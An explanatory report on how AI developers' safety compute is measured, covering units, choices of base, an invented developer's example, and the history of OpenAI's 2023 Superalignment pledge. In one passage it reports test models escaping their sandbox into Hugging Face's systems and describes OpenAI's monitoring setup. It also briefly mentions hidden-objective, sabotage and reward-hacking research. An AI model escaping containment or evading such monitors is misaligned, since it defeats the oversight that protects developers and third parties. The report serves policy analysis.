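# Measuring the compute AI developers devote to safety research

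## What compute is and how an AI developer divides it

Compute is the computing work that specialised chips do, or can do, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI developers sometimes promise to give a stated share of their compute to safety research, and outsiders sometimes ask them to. Safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI promised it 20 percent in 2023. The share is the compute that goes to safety divided by a larger total, and a company can calculate very different percentages from the same chips and the same work.

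The chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Thousands of chips work together in a data centre. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication.

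### Why safety researchers need compute

Much safety research is experimental, and the experiments run on the same chips as the developer's other work. For some experiments, researchers have to train a model specially. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes research in which one team gives a language model a hidden objective and another team tries to detect that objective. The researchers have to make both this model and an ordinary one for comparison.

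Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, developers test for sabotage and for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers repeat each test many times because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, run it on a lot of text and record the activity of its internal units. They often then train a second network to sort that activity into patterns a person can recognise.

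These jobs need very different amounts of compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, and about six in training. Running 10,000 test conversations of 20,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a fairly small test model, with 10 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, three hundred times as much. So a safety team can run many evaluations on a small fraction of a company's chips. It needs more compute when it trains its own models, or when it has to work at length on the largest ones because a method that succeeds on a small model may fail on a large one.

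### Ways of stating an amount

Some units of compute measure work done, and others measure the capacity to do it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models national competition over AI, treats this as the difference between a stock and a flow, with FLOP as a quantity and FLOP per second as a rate. Converting capacity to a quantity requires multiplying it by time. The table expresses one small job, five Nvidia H100 chips running for two days, in each of the five units in common use.

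| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Five H100s for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic performed | Chip time that stood idle; whether the arithmetic was any use | about 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chip-hour | Time for which a chip is reserved or running | How fast the chip is and how hard it works | 240 |
| H100-equivalent | Peak speed of a group of chips, whatever their make | Memory, networking, and the speed reached in practice | 5 |
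| Megawatt | Electrical capacity | How much computing each watt yields | about 0.007 |
| Money | What the developer pays | Differences in price between chips, contracts and years | $360 to $720 |

The FLOP figure is the running time in seconds multiplied by the number of chips, their peak FLOP per second and their utilisation, a formula taken from *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak performance, or of its available time, that is put to use, and the paper treats 30 percent as a reasonable baseline for training. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and double that on less precise 8-bit numbers, so the same two days at the same utilisation would yield twice the FLOP with 8-bit numbers. The table's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour is the one Denain and Wu (2026) assume for their own conversions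 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Developers use chips of different makes and ages, which H100-equivalents express in a single unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But peak arithmetic speed is only one part of a chip's performance. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

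The same allocation of chips can give a safety team different shares of compute, depending on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of an H100 at 1,453 watts, including its part of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Suppose a developer's fleet (all the capacity it has in operation, owned or rented) uses half its power for each type of chip, and the safety team has only H100s, which draw a tenth of the fleet's power. The team then has 10 percent of the power, 12 percent of the chip-hours and 7 percent of the H100-equivalents. A team with older chips therefore has its largest share when compute is measured in chip-hours.

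The measured growth rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity in H100-equivalents more than quadrupled, from about 386,000 to 1.7 million, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

### Where the compute goes

A frontier developer, one that builds models near the limit of what AI can currently do, uses compute to develop models and to run them. During development, researchers try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scale, generate synthetic training data, and train some models that the company never releases. They then do the final training run, which produces the released model. At each of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, this run accounted for less than half of the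 spending on research compute.

A final run usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Post-training then makes the model a usable product, partly by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, while Chan and colleagues list pre-training, mid-training and post-training as separate uses, alongside evaluation and experimentation. Two careful accounts of the same company could therefore give different figures for how much training it did.

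Running a trained model is called inference. Developers run models for customers, as when a chatbot answers a question, but also internally, as coding assistants and research agents for their own staff. Those agents do research work, but an accountant might classify the compute they use as inference. Research compute is the compute used to develop models rather than serve users, and its boundary becomes harder to draw as developers hand more of their research to AI.

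Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies already track compute meticulously, because it is expensive and pre-training needs months of planning and dedicated hardware. They think the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories. Safety work makes this harder because it occurs in almost every category: test models are among the experiments, training a product to refuse dangerous requests is part of post-training, and screening customers' conversations for misuse is inference.

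### How developers obtain it, and why the uses compete

Google and Meta mostly own their chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. The rest go to other internal uses, such as ranking advertisements, and, in Google's case, to cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent from cloud companies. Developers can also rent capacity from rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

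Renting at this scale means signing contracts years ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's share offering listed $417 billion in contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, plus further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. By November an amended filing put the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion, or under 8 percent, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). "Secured" compute may therefore refer to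 chips already running or to chips not yet made.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the contracted money however little its models are used. Such contracts give a developer a strong reason to keep its chips busy with paying work, and there is plenty of it. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. Since the same chip can train a model, test one or run one for customers, an hour spent on one of these uses is unavailable for the others.

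Some inference does not compete with research for chips. Cloud companies host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developer may lack operational control of those chips, in which case, as Epoch AI notes, it cannot move them to research. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, has described a continual internal competition in which more compute for research leaves less for deployment. A commenter at ChinaTalk objected that research teams get budgets fixed in advance and queue enough experiments to fill them. The comment is anonymous and therefore weak evidence, but it is compatible with Heim's account. If budgets work that way, teams compete for compute when the company sets the budgets rather than hour by hour, and that is when safety teams gain or lose theirs.

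### The fraction and its five choices

Every stated share of compute comes down to one division:

**share = safety compute over the window ÷ base over the window**

The window is the period over which the company adds up its compute, and the base is the total it divides by. The base might be the compute used for final training runs, all research compute or the compute of the entire fleet. Anyone calculating the share must also decide beforehand what counts as safety compute. A narrow count includes only compute used by teams whose job is safety research, while a broad one adds evaluations before release, safety training of the product and the screening of customers' conversations.

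The base may grow with the company or stay fixed at its size on a baseline date. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date", which fixed the base in July 2023. If the base is fixed, the denominator is the capacity on that date multiplied by the length of the window, so it excludes chips that arrive later. The window can be a month or several years, and over several years a company may deliver most of the promised compute near the end.

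Finally, a company can count the compute it allocates to a team, as chips assigned in a budget or quota, or the compute the team uses. If a team has a quota of 1,000 chips and half of them sit idle for a week, the company would count 1,000 chips for that week by allocation but 500 by use.

### One budget, several shares

Oxbow, an invented developer, has only H100 chips: 8,000 from January to June and 32,000 from July to December. A chip-year is one chip for one year, or 8,760 chip-hours, so Oxbow has 20,000 chip-years over the year. It assigns 10,000 to serving customers. The other 10,000 are research compute: 6,500 for experiments, 2,500 for final training runs including post-training, and 1,000 for the AI agents its researchers use.

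Oxbow's experiments include the work of a safety team with a quota of 600 chips all year. The team's jobs run on those chips 70 percent of the time, so it uses 420 chip-years. Oxbow also uses 200 chip-years for safety evaluations before releases, 200 for training its product to refuse harmful requests, and 400 for filters that screen customers' conversations. Its safety work comes to 1,400 chip-years if the team's full quota is counted.

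| Safety compute (chip-years) | Base (chip-years) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team's quota, July to December (300) | Whole fleet, July to December (16,000) | 1.9% |
| Time the safety team's jobs ran (420) | Whole fleet over the year (20,000) | 2.1% |
| Safety team's quota (600) | Whole fleet over the year (20,000) | 3.0% |
| Safety team's quota (600) | Research compute over the year (10,000) | 6.0% |
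| All safety work (1,400) | Whole fleet over the year (20,000) | 7.0% |
| Safety team's quota (600) | January fleet, held fixed for the year (8,000) | 7.5% |
| Safety team's quota (600) | Experiments only (6,500) | 9.2% |
| All safety work (1,400) | January fleet, held fixed for the year (8,000) | 17.5% |

Oxbow could publish any of these figures without an arithmetic error, but some are better than others. The 2.1 percent figure divides busy time by a total that includes idle time. If the rest of the fleet was idle as often, counting only busy time in both would bring the figure nearer to 3 percent. The 1.9 percent figure is fair for the second half of the year, when the team kept its 600 chips while the fleet quadrupled, but the same quota was 7.5 percent of the fleet in the first half. The 17.5 percent figure is the hardest to defend because its numerator includes growth that its denominator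 leaves out. Oxbow's filters screen more conversations as its business grows, and they do most of that screening on chips installed in July.

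## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent and what became of it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had at the time to research on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and they started a team called Superalignment with the goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years.

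Sutskever and Leike wanted so much compute because they planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, and then run it at a vast scale. The usual way to align a model relied on people judging its answers, and the two expected this to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them. To build the system, the team would have to find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to assess, partly by having other AI systems help with the assessment. The team would also have to search the trained system for problematic behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

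Training those models would take a lot of compute, and running many copies of an automated researcher could take even more. A team with this plan might reasonably use little compute in its first year and much more in its last, so it is harder to judge from the early months whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

### What the announcement promised

Sutskever and Leike stated the pledge twice, with slightly different wording. In the opening paragraph, they wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they again pledged 20 percent of the compute "secured to date", this time "over the next four years", and gave its purpose as solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. Only the second version gives a time period, and they set no schedule within it.

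Both versions of the pledge cover only compute "secured to date," so it promised less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total compute, and the gap widens as the company grows. OpenAI did not say whether "secured" included chips still to be delivered. It also did not give the total in chips, dollars or any other unit, so outsiders could not work out what 20 percent of it came to.

Who would receive the compute is less clear than what the 20 percent was a share of. "This effort" follows a mention of the new team, so a reader of the opening paragraph could reasonably conclude that the team would get the compute. In the longer version, the compute is for work on the problem. Sutskever and Leike then called the team their "chief basic research bet" but added that they expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment. If another OpenAI team used compute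 to make a Superalignment method work in a product, that compute would arguably count toward the 20 percent. But it would be odd for the chief bet to receive only a small part of the total.

The announcement was clearer about what lay outside the pledge. It described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias and several other risks. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with fraud is safety work, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the 20 percent was meant to cover it.

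In its announcement of the pledge, OpenAI named no one to track the compute and set no date for reporting on it. The announcement was partly a recruitment notice, with links to job applications at the end, and the compute was an attraction for researchers who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. OpenAI probably didn't write the announcement with an audit in mind.

Shorter versions of the pledge appeared almost at once, including one from Leike. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) kept the pledge's full wording but also quoted a post in which Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Anyone who saw only the post would have thought the 20 percent applied to all of OpenAI's compute.

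Journalists left out different parts of the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept the fixed date, with "today's secured computing power", but omitted the four years. The South China Morning Post kept the four years but omitted "to date". It wrote of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader can take to include chips that OpenAI had yet to buy. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion column for the technology news site The Information, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of "its compute resources" to the team. This wording omitted both the date and the period, and made the team the sole recipient.

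Shapira's version of the pledge is closest to what people remember. It is also the most generous to the team, which would control a fifth of the company's chips, even as the company grew, for as long as the pledge lasted.

### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Within days, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team had never received the promised compute.

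Kahn's half a dozen anonymous sources, all familiar with the team's work, agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They were using the base from OpenAI's original announcement, not one of the looser versions in the press.

According to these sources, the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and received far less than the pledge implied. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. The sources told Kahn that senior staff routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

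The refusals matter because a small share does not by itself mean that a team is short of compute. Twenty-five people in their first year may not have enough experiments ready to fill a fifth of a large company's chips. If the team repeatedly asked for more and was refused, it had work waiting. One source said that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. Kahn does not report how often OpenAI turned down other teams' flex requests. With chips in short supply, OpenAI may have refused those teams too, which would make the refusals weaker evidence that it gave this team low priority. They would still be hard to reconcile with a public promise to reserve compute for the team's work.

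One of the sources also said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent, and that the team was left with three possible readings:

- 20 percent in each of the four years
- 5 percent a year for four years
- perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with the bulk of the commitment in the fourth

Under the first reading, OpenAI promised four times as much compute as under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for most of the period and still be on schedule. It is hard to believe that many of the researchers who joined in 2023 understood the pledge that way, but the announcement does not rule it out, and it would fit a plan that needed most of its compute late.

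Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Five sources told Kahn that access to compute got worse after this. Sutskever no longer helped direct the team, and in the sources' view nobody else on it had enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. Another source disputed this, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

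The two accounts could both be partly true, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November. If the five are right, the team lost its compute largely because its leader lost a power struggle. But if the shortage was there all along, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge, even when the person who co-wrote it was chief scientist and sat on the board.

All of this rests on anonymous sources, who told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI or both. The fear about shares had a basis, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested equity from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never enforced the provision, that he had not known about it, and that OpenAI was changing its exit paperwork. The agreements are a good reason for anonymity, but the sources may not be neutral, since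 several may have been close colleagues who had just lost their team.

Leike gave the main on-the-record account. When he resigned, he wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This supports the general story the sources told Kahn but is milder, since Leike wrote "sometimes" where their account had "routinely". In these remarks he gave no percentage and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge.

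In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew's summary, the Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

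That number probably did not come from the documents behind the investigation. Tech Brew describes them as Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, took while working at OpenAI. Amodei had left before the team existed. Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors before they fired Altman, when the team was barely four months old. The figure more likely came from people Farrow and Marantz interviewed, perhaps including some who had spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may be less independent than they look.

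Tech Brew's summary also omits the total against which the percentage was measured. If the team had 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute in early 2024, that was a somewhat larger share of what the company had secured by July 2023, because the company was growing. If the figure came from counting chips, the age of the hardware would make the team's real share smaller, since old chips do less work than new ones. Neither correction could plausibly bring the team near 20 percent. Taken at face value, 1 to 2 percent is below even the 5 percent a year of the reading that spread the pledge out. It matches the third reading, in which the large amounts would have come in the fourth year, when the team no longer existed.

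Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI, arguing that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in California in 2026. Sworn testimony in the case might have settled the matter, but the published excerpts of Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, are mostly about Altman's firing and do not mention the team's compute. Asked why he had left, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. This differs from Leike's reason but does not contradict what Leike said about compute. At the trial, Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

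Rosie Campbell's testimony came closest to addressing compute. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. The Piedmont Exedra reports that a lawyer asked her on cross-examination whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The newspaper's account of her testimony gives no figure for any team's share of compute.

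It also says Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, about seven months after Kahn reported its end. Kahn's date is more reliable because he wrote within days of the event and OpenAI described the reorganisation that month. Campbell or the reporter may have conflated the disbanding of two teams. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in the trial, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's mission as a whole, so the verdict does not show how much compute the team had.

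The public record firmly establishes only that OpenAI made the pledge in writing, that one of the team's two leaders complained publicly about compute, and that OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three of the four years remaining. The team's share of compute was very likely far below 20 percent. That claim comes from six anonymous sources, but their accounts agreed with each other and were broadly consistent with Leike's posts, and OpenAI did not respond when given the chance. The figure of 1 to 2 percent is less certain. Only one person said that OpenAI never settled on a metric, although this is easy to believe because the announcement was vague.

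### From one problem to safety in general

OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation. About two weeks after the resignations, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. One argument for that arrangement is that safety researchers who work apart from the people building the models may find it harder to influence them. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The change also made the pledge harder to check. While the team existed, anyone with access to the budget could look up its quota, but afterwards someone would have had to decide, project by project, which of the division's experiments were about aligning superintelligence.

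Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a post. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. The passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20 percent.

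In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI. The first was whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their version of the pledge left out the baseline date and the period, and widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety research as a whole.

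OpenAI accepted the broader reading of who would receive the compute and broadened it further. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over a multi-year period, and had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company rather than one team. Altman posted a similar statement on X at about the same time, saying that OpenAI had committed the compute the previous July to "safety efforts across the entire company".

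| Version | Recipient | Base | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening paragraph | "This effort" | Compute "secured to date" | None |
| OpenAI's announcement, main text | The problem of superintelligence alignment | Compute "secured to date" | The next four years |
| The Decoder | The goal of aligning superintelligence | "Today's secured computing power" | None |
| South China Morning Post | The problem of superintelligence alignment | Compute power "secured", with no clear date | The next four years |
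| Shapira | The Superalignment team | "Its compute resources" | None |
| The senators' question | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | None |
| Kwon's reply | Safety efforts across the company | OpenAI's computing resources, "at least" 20 percent | Several years |
| Altman's post | Safety efforts across the company | Computing resources, "at least" 20 percent | None |

Kwon could fairly object that the press, and perhaps the team itself, had wrongly treated the whole 20 percent as the team's. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement does not support the claim that the pledge was always for safety in general. In it, Sutskever and Leike listed work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias as separate from the new effort, whereas the 2024 wording allowed OpenAI to count all of that work.

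Changing what is counted can greatly change the share without anyone doing more safety research. For Oxbow, the invented developer, counting all safety work instead of the safety team's quota raised the share of the whole fleet from 3 to 7 percent.

Read literally, the change to the base makes OpenAI's promise broader and more demanding, because 20 percent of its current computing resources is much more than 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025 alone. But Altman was referring back to the announcement and may have left out "secured to date" for brevity. His wording does not settle which total he meant. "At least" also strengthens the promise by making 20 percent a minimum, but the size of that minimum is unclear unless the total is specified.

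Neither Kwon nor Altman gave a figure for the compute that safety work had received up to then, though that would have been the simplest answer to Kahn's sources. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to withhold it, because competitors could have calculated its total compute from an amount and a percentage together. But OpenAI could have published the percentage alone, with a sentence on what was included.

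The pledge's four years, counted from the announcement, end in July 2027. If the pledge is read as company-wide, OpenAI can still maintain that it is keeping it, and an outsider without access to its compute records cannot show otherwise. The outlook is poorer for the pledge's original recipient. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This offhand answer is weak evidence of what a large company's researchers do, and OpenAI still employed senior alignment staff in 2026. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", an even looser category than the one he had used in 2024.

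### The other 20 percent

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, this time for the compute used by its new safety monitoring. The month before, models that it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. Some of those resources went into monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), automated systems read the reasoning that a model writes out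 before it acts, while others monitor its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, the run stops.

OpenAI put the monitoring system's compute use at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". At the time, the monitored inference included all use of Astra, as well as training runs and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level could use tools. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute this represented. If the monitored inference took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring it would require another 2 percent.

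The monitoring also differs from the work Sutskever and Leike had planned. It covers models that OpenAI is already training and using, whereas they wanted the compute for research into controlling much more capable ones. OpenAI could reasonably count the monitoring towards its company-wide commitment of 2024, but it would have a much weaker case for counting it towards the 2023 pledge, unless the monitoring methods came out of the research on superintelligence.

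## Share of what: training, research or the whole fleet

Twenty percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024 could mean about $96 million, a fifth of what the company spent on final training runs, or about $1.4 billion, a fifth of its whole compute bill. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was based on an earlier total, so neither figure is the amount it promised, but 2024 is the year for which outsiders know the most about how the company divided its compute.

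| Base | OpenAI's spending in 2024 | 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $480 million | $96 million |
| Everything OpenAI recorded as training | $3 billion | $600 million |
| All research compute | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| All the compute OpenAI paid for | $6.8 billion | $1.36 billion |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, which took its totals from reports in The Information and The New York Times. These reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research, but it had amortised that cost, spreading it over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which would put the research bill for 2024 at $2 billion. If OpenAI spread it over three years, the bill was $3 billion, and 20 percent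 of all research compute was $1.2 billion.

The newspapers' figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a forecast. Epoch AI still thinks the totals are roughly right, because OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and reportedly lost a lot of money.

OpenAI's compute bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of it went to research. A fifth would be about $3.3 billion if measured against the whole bill, or about $1.6 billion if measured against research alone.

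### The final training run

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run more accurately than the cost of most other uses of a developer's chips, because a big run occupies a known type of chip in a large building for months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

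Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. Multiplying the middle values gives about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 alone probably accounts for most of the $480 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars, sometimes with very little information. Its high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times its low one.

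OpenAI must know these costs far more precisely, and final training is a clearly defined base, but a small one. Suppose OpenAI had given safety research a tenth of its research compute in 2024, or $500 million. It could then have truthfully announced that safety got more compute than the final training of all its released models put together. A reader would probably picture much more than a tenth. A promise to give safety 20 percent as much compute as final training runs would have come to less than 2 percent of research compute.

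The base also depends on the release schedule. The share is undefined in a quarter when a developer finishes no training run, and finishing a very large run can halve safety's share even if safety research uses as much compute as before.

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual in spending so little of its research compute on final runs by looking at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting Epoch AI's estimates of the FLOP that went into each released model to dollars. They matched each year of spending to models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before it comes out.

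Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

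The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. Much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 percent, which is a lower bound for the remaining models because the base still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu put that base, MiniMax's research compute, at $141 million over twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the share lower.

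Z.ai's share is probably slightly too high as well, because its $216 million covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns. All these corrections would lower the shares, so final runs were very likely a minority of research spending at both companies.

### What counts as training

A promise of 20 percent of "training compute" is ambiguous because the amount depends on what the developer counts as training. OpenAI recorded $3 billion of spending as training in 2024, about six times what Epoch AI thinks the company spent on final training runs. Some of the difference must be trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added training and research spending together.

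Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so lawmakers have had to define training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's preamble counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward that total. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on applying the rules. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear counting rules leave loopholes for developers, and proposed seven principles for closing them without discouraging work that reduces risk.

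Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces to train another. The chips that produce it are doing inference, but the AI Act counts this compute towards the trained model's total. Denain and Wu instead treat it as part of the research that comes before the final training run.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, makes the total even more ambiguous. Suppose training the large model took 100 units of compute, generating examples with it took 10, and training the small model on those examples took 5. The small model's training compute is 5 units if only its own run counts, 15 if generating the examples counts too, and 115 if the large model's training is also included.

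The large model may belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. Anthropic's chips were doing inference when Claude wrote those answers, but the same computation produced training data for MiniMax.

Failed runs belong in the base. A share is supposed to show how a developer divided its chips, and a run that crashes or produces a disappointing model still occupies chips that nobody else can use in the meantime. A regulator interested in what a released model can do might reasonably ignore that compute, because it adds nothing to the released model.

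Reused models make the largest difference. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 100 units of compute, then makes five products from it, using 5 more units for each. Counting the base model toward every product gives 105 units per product and 525 in total, but the developer used only 125 units. A 20 percent share would be 105 units of the first total or 25 of the second.

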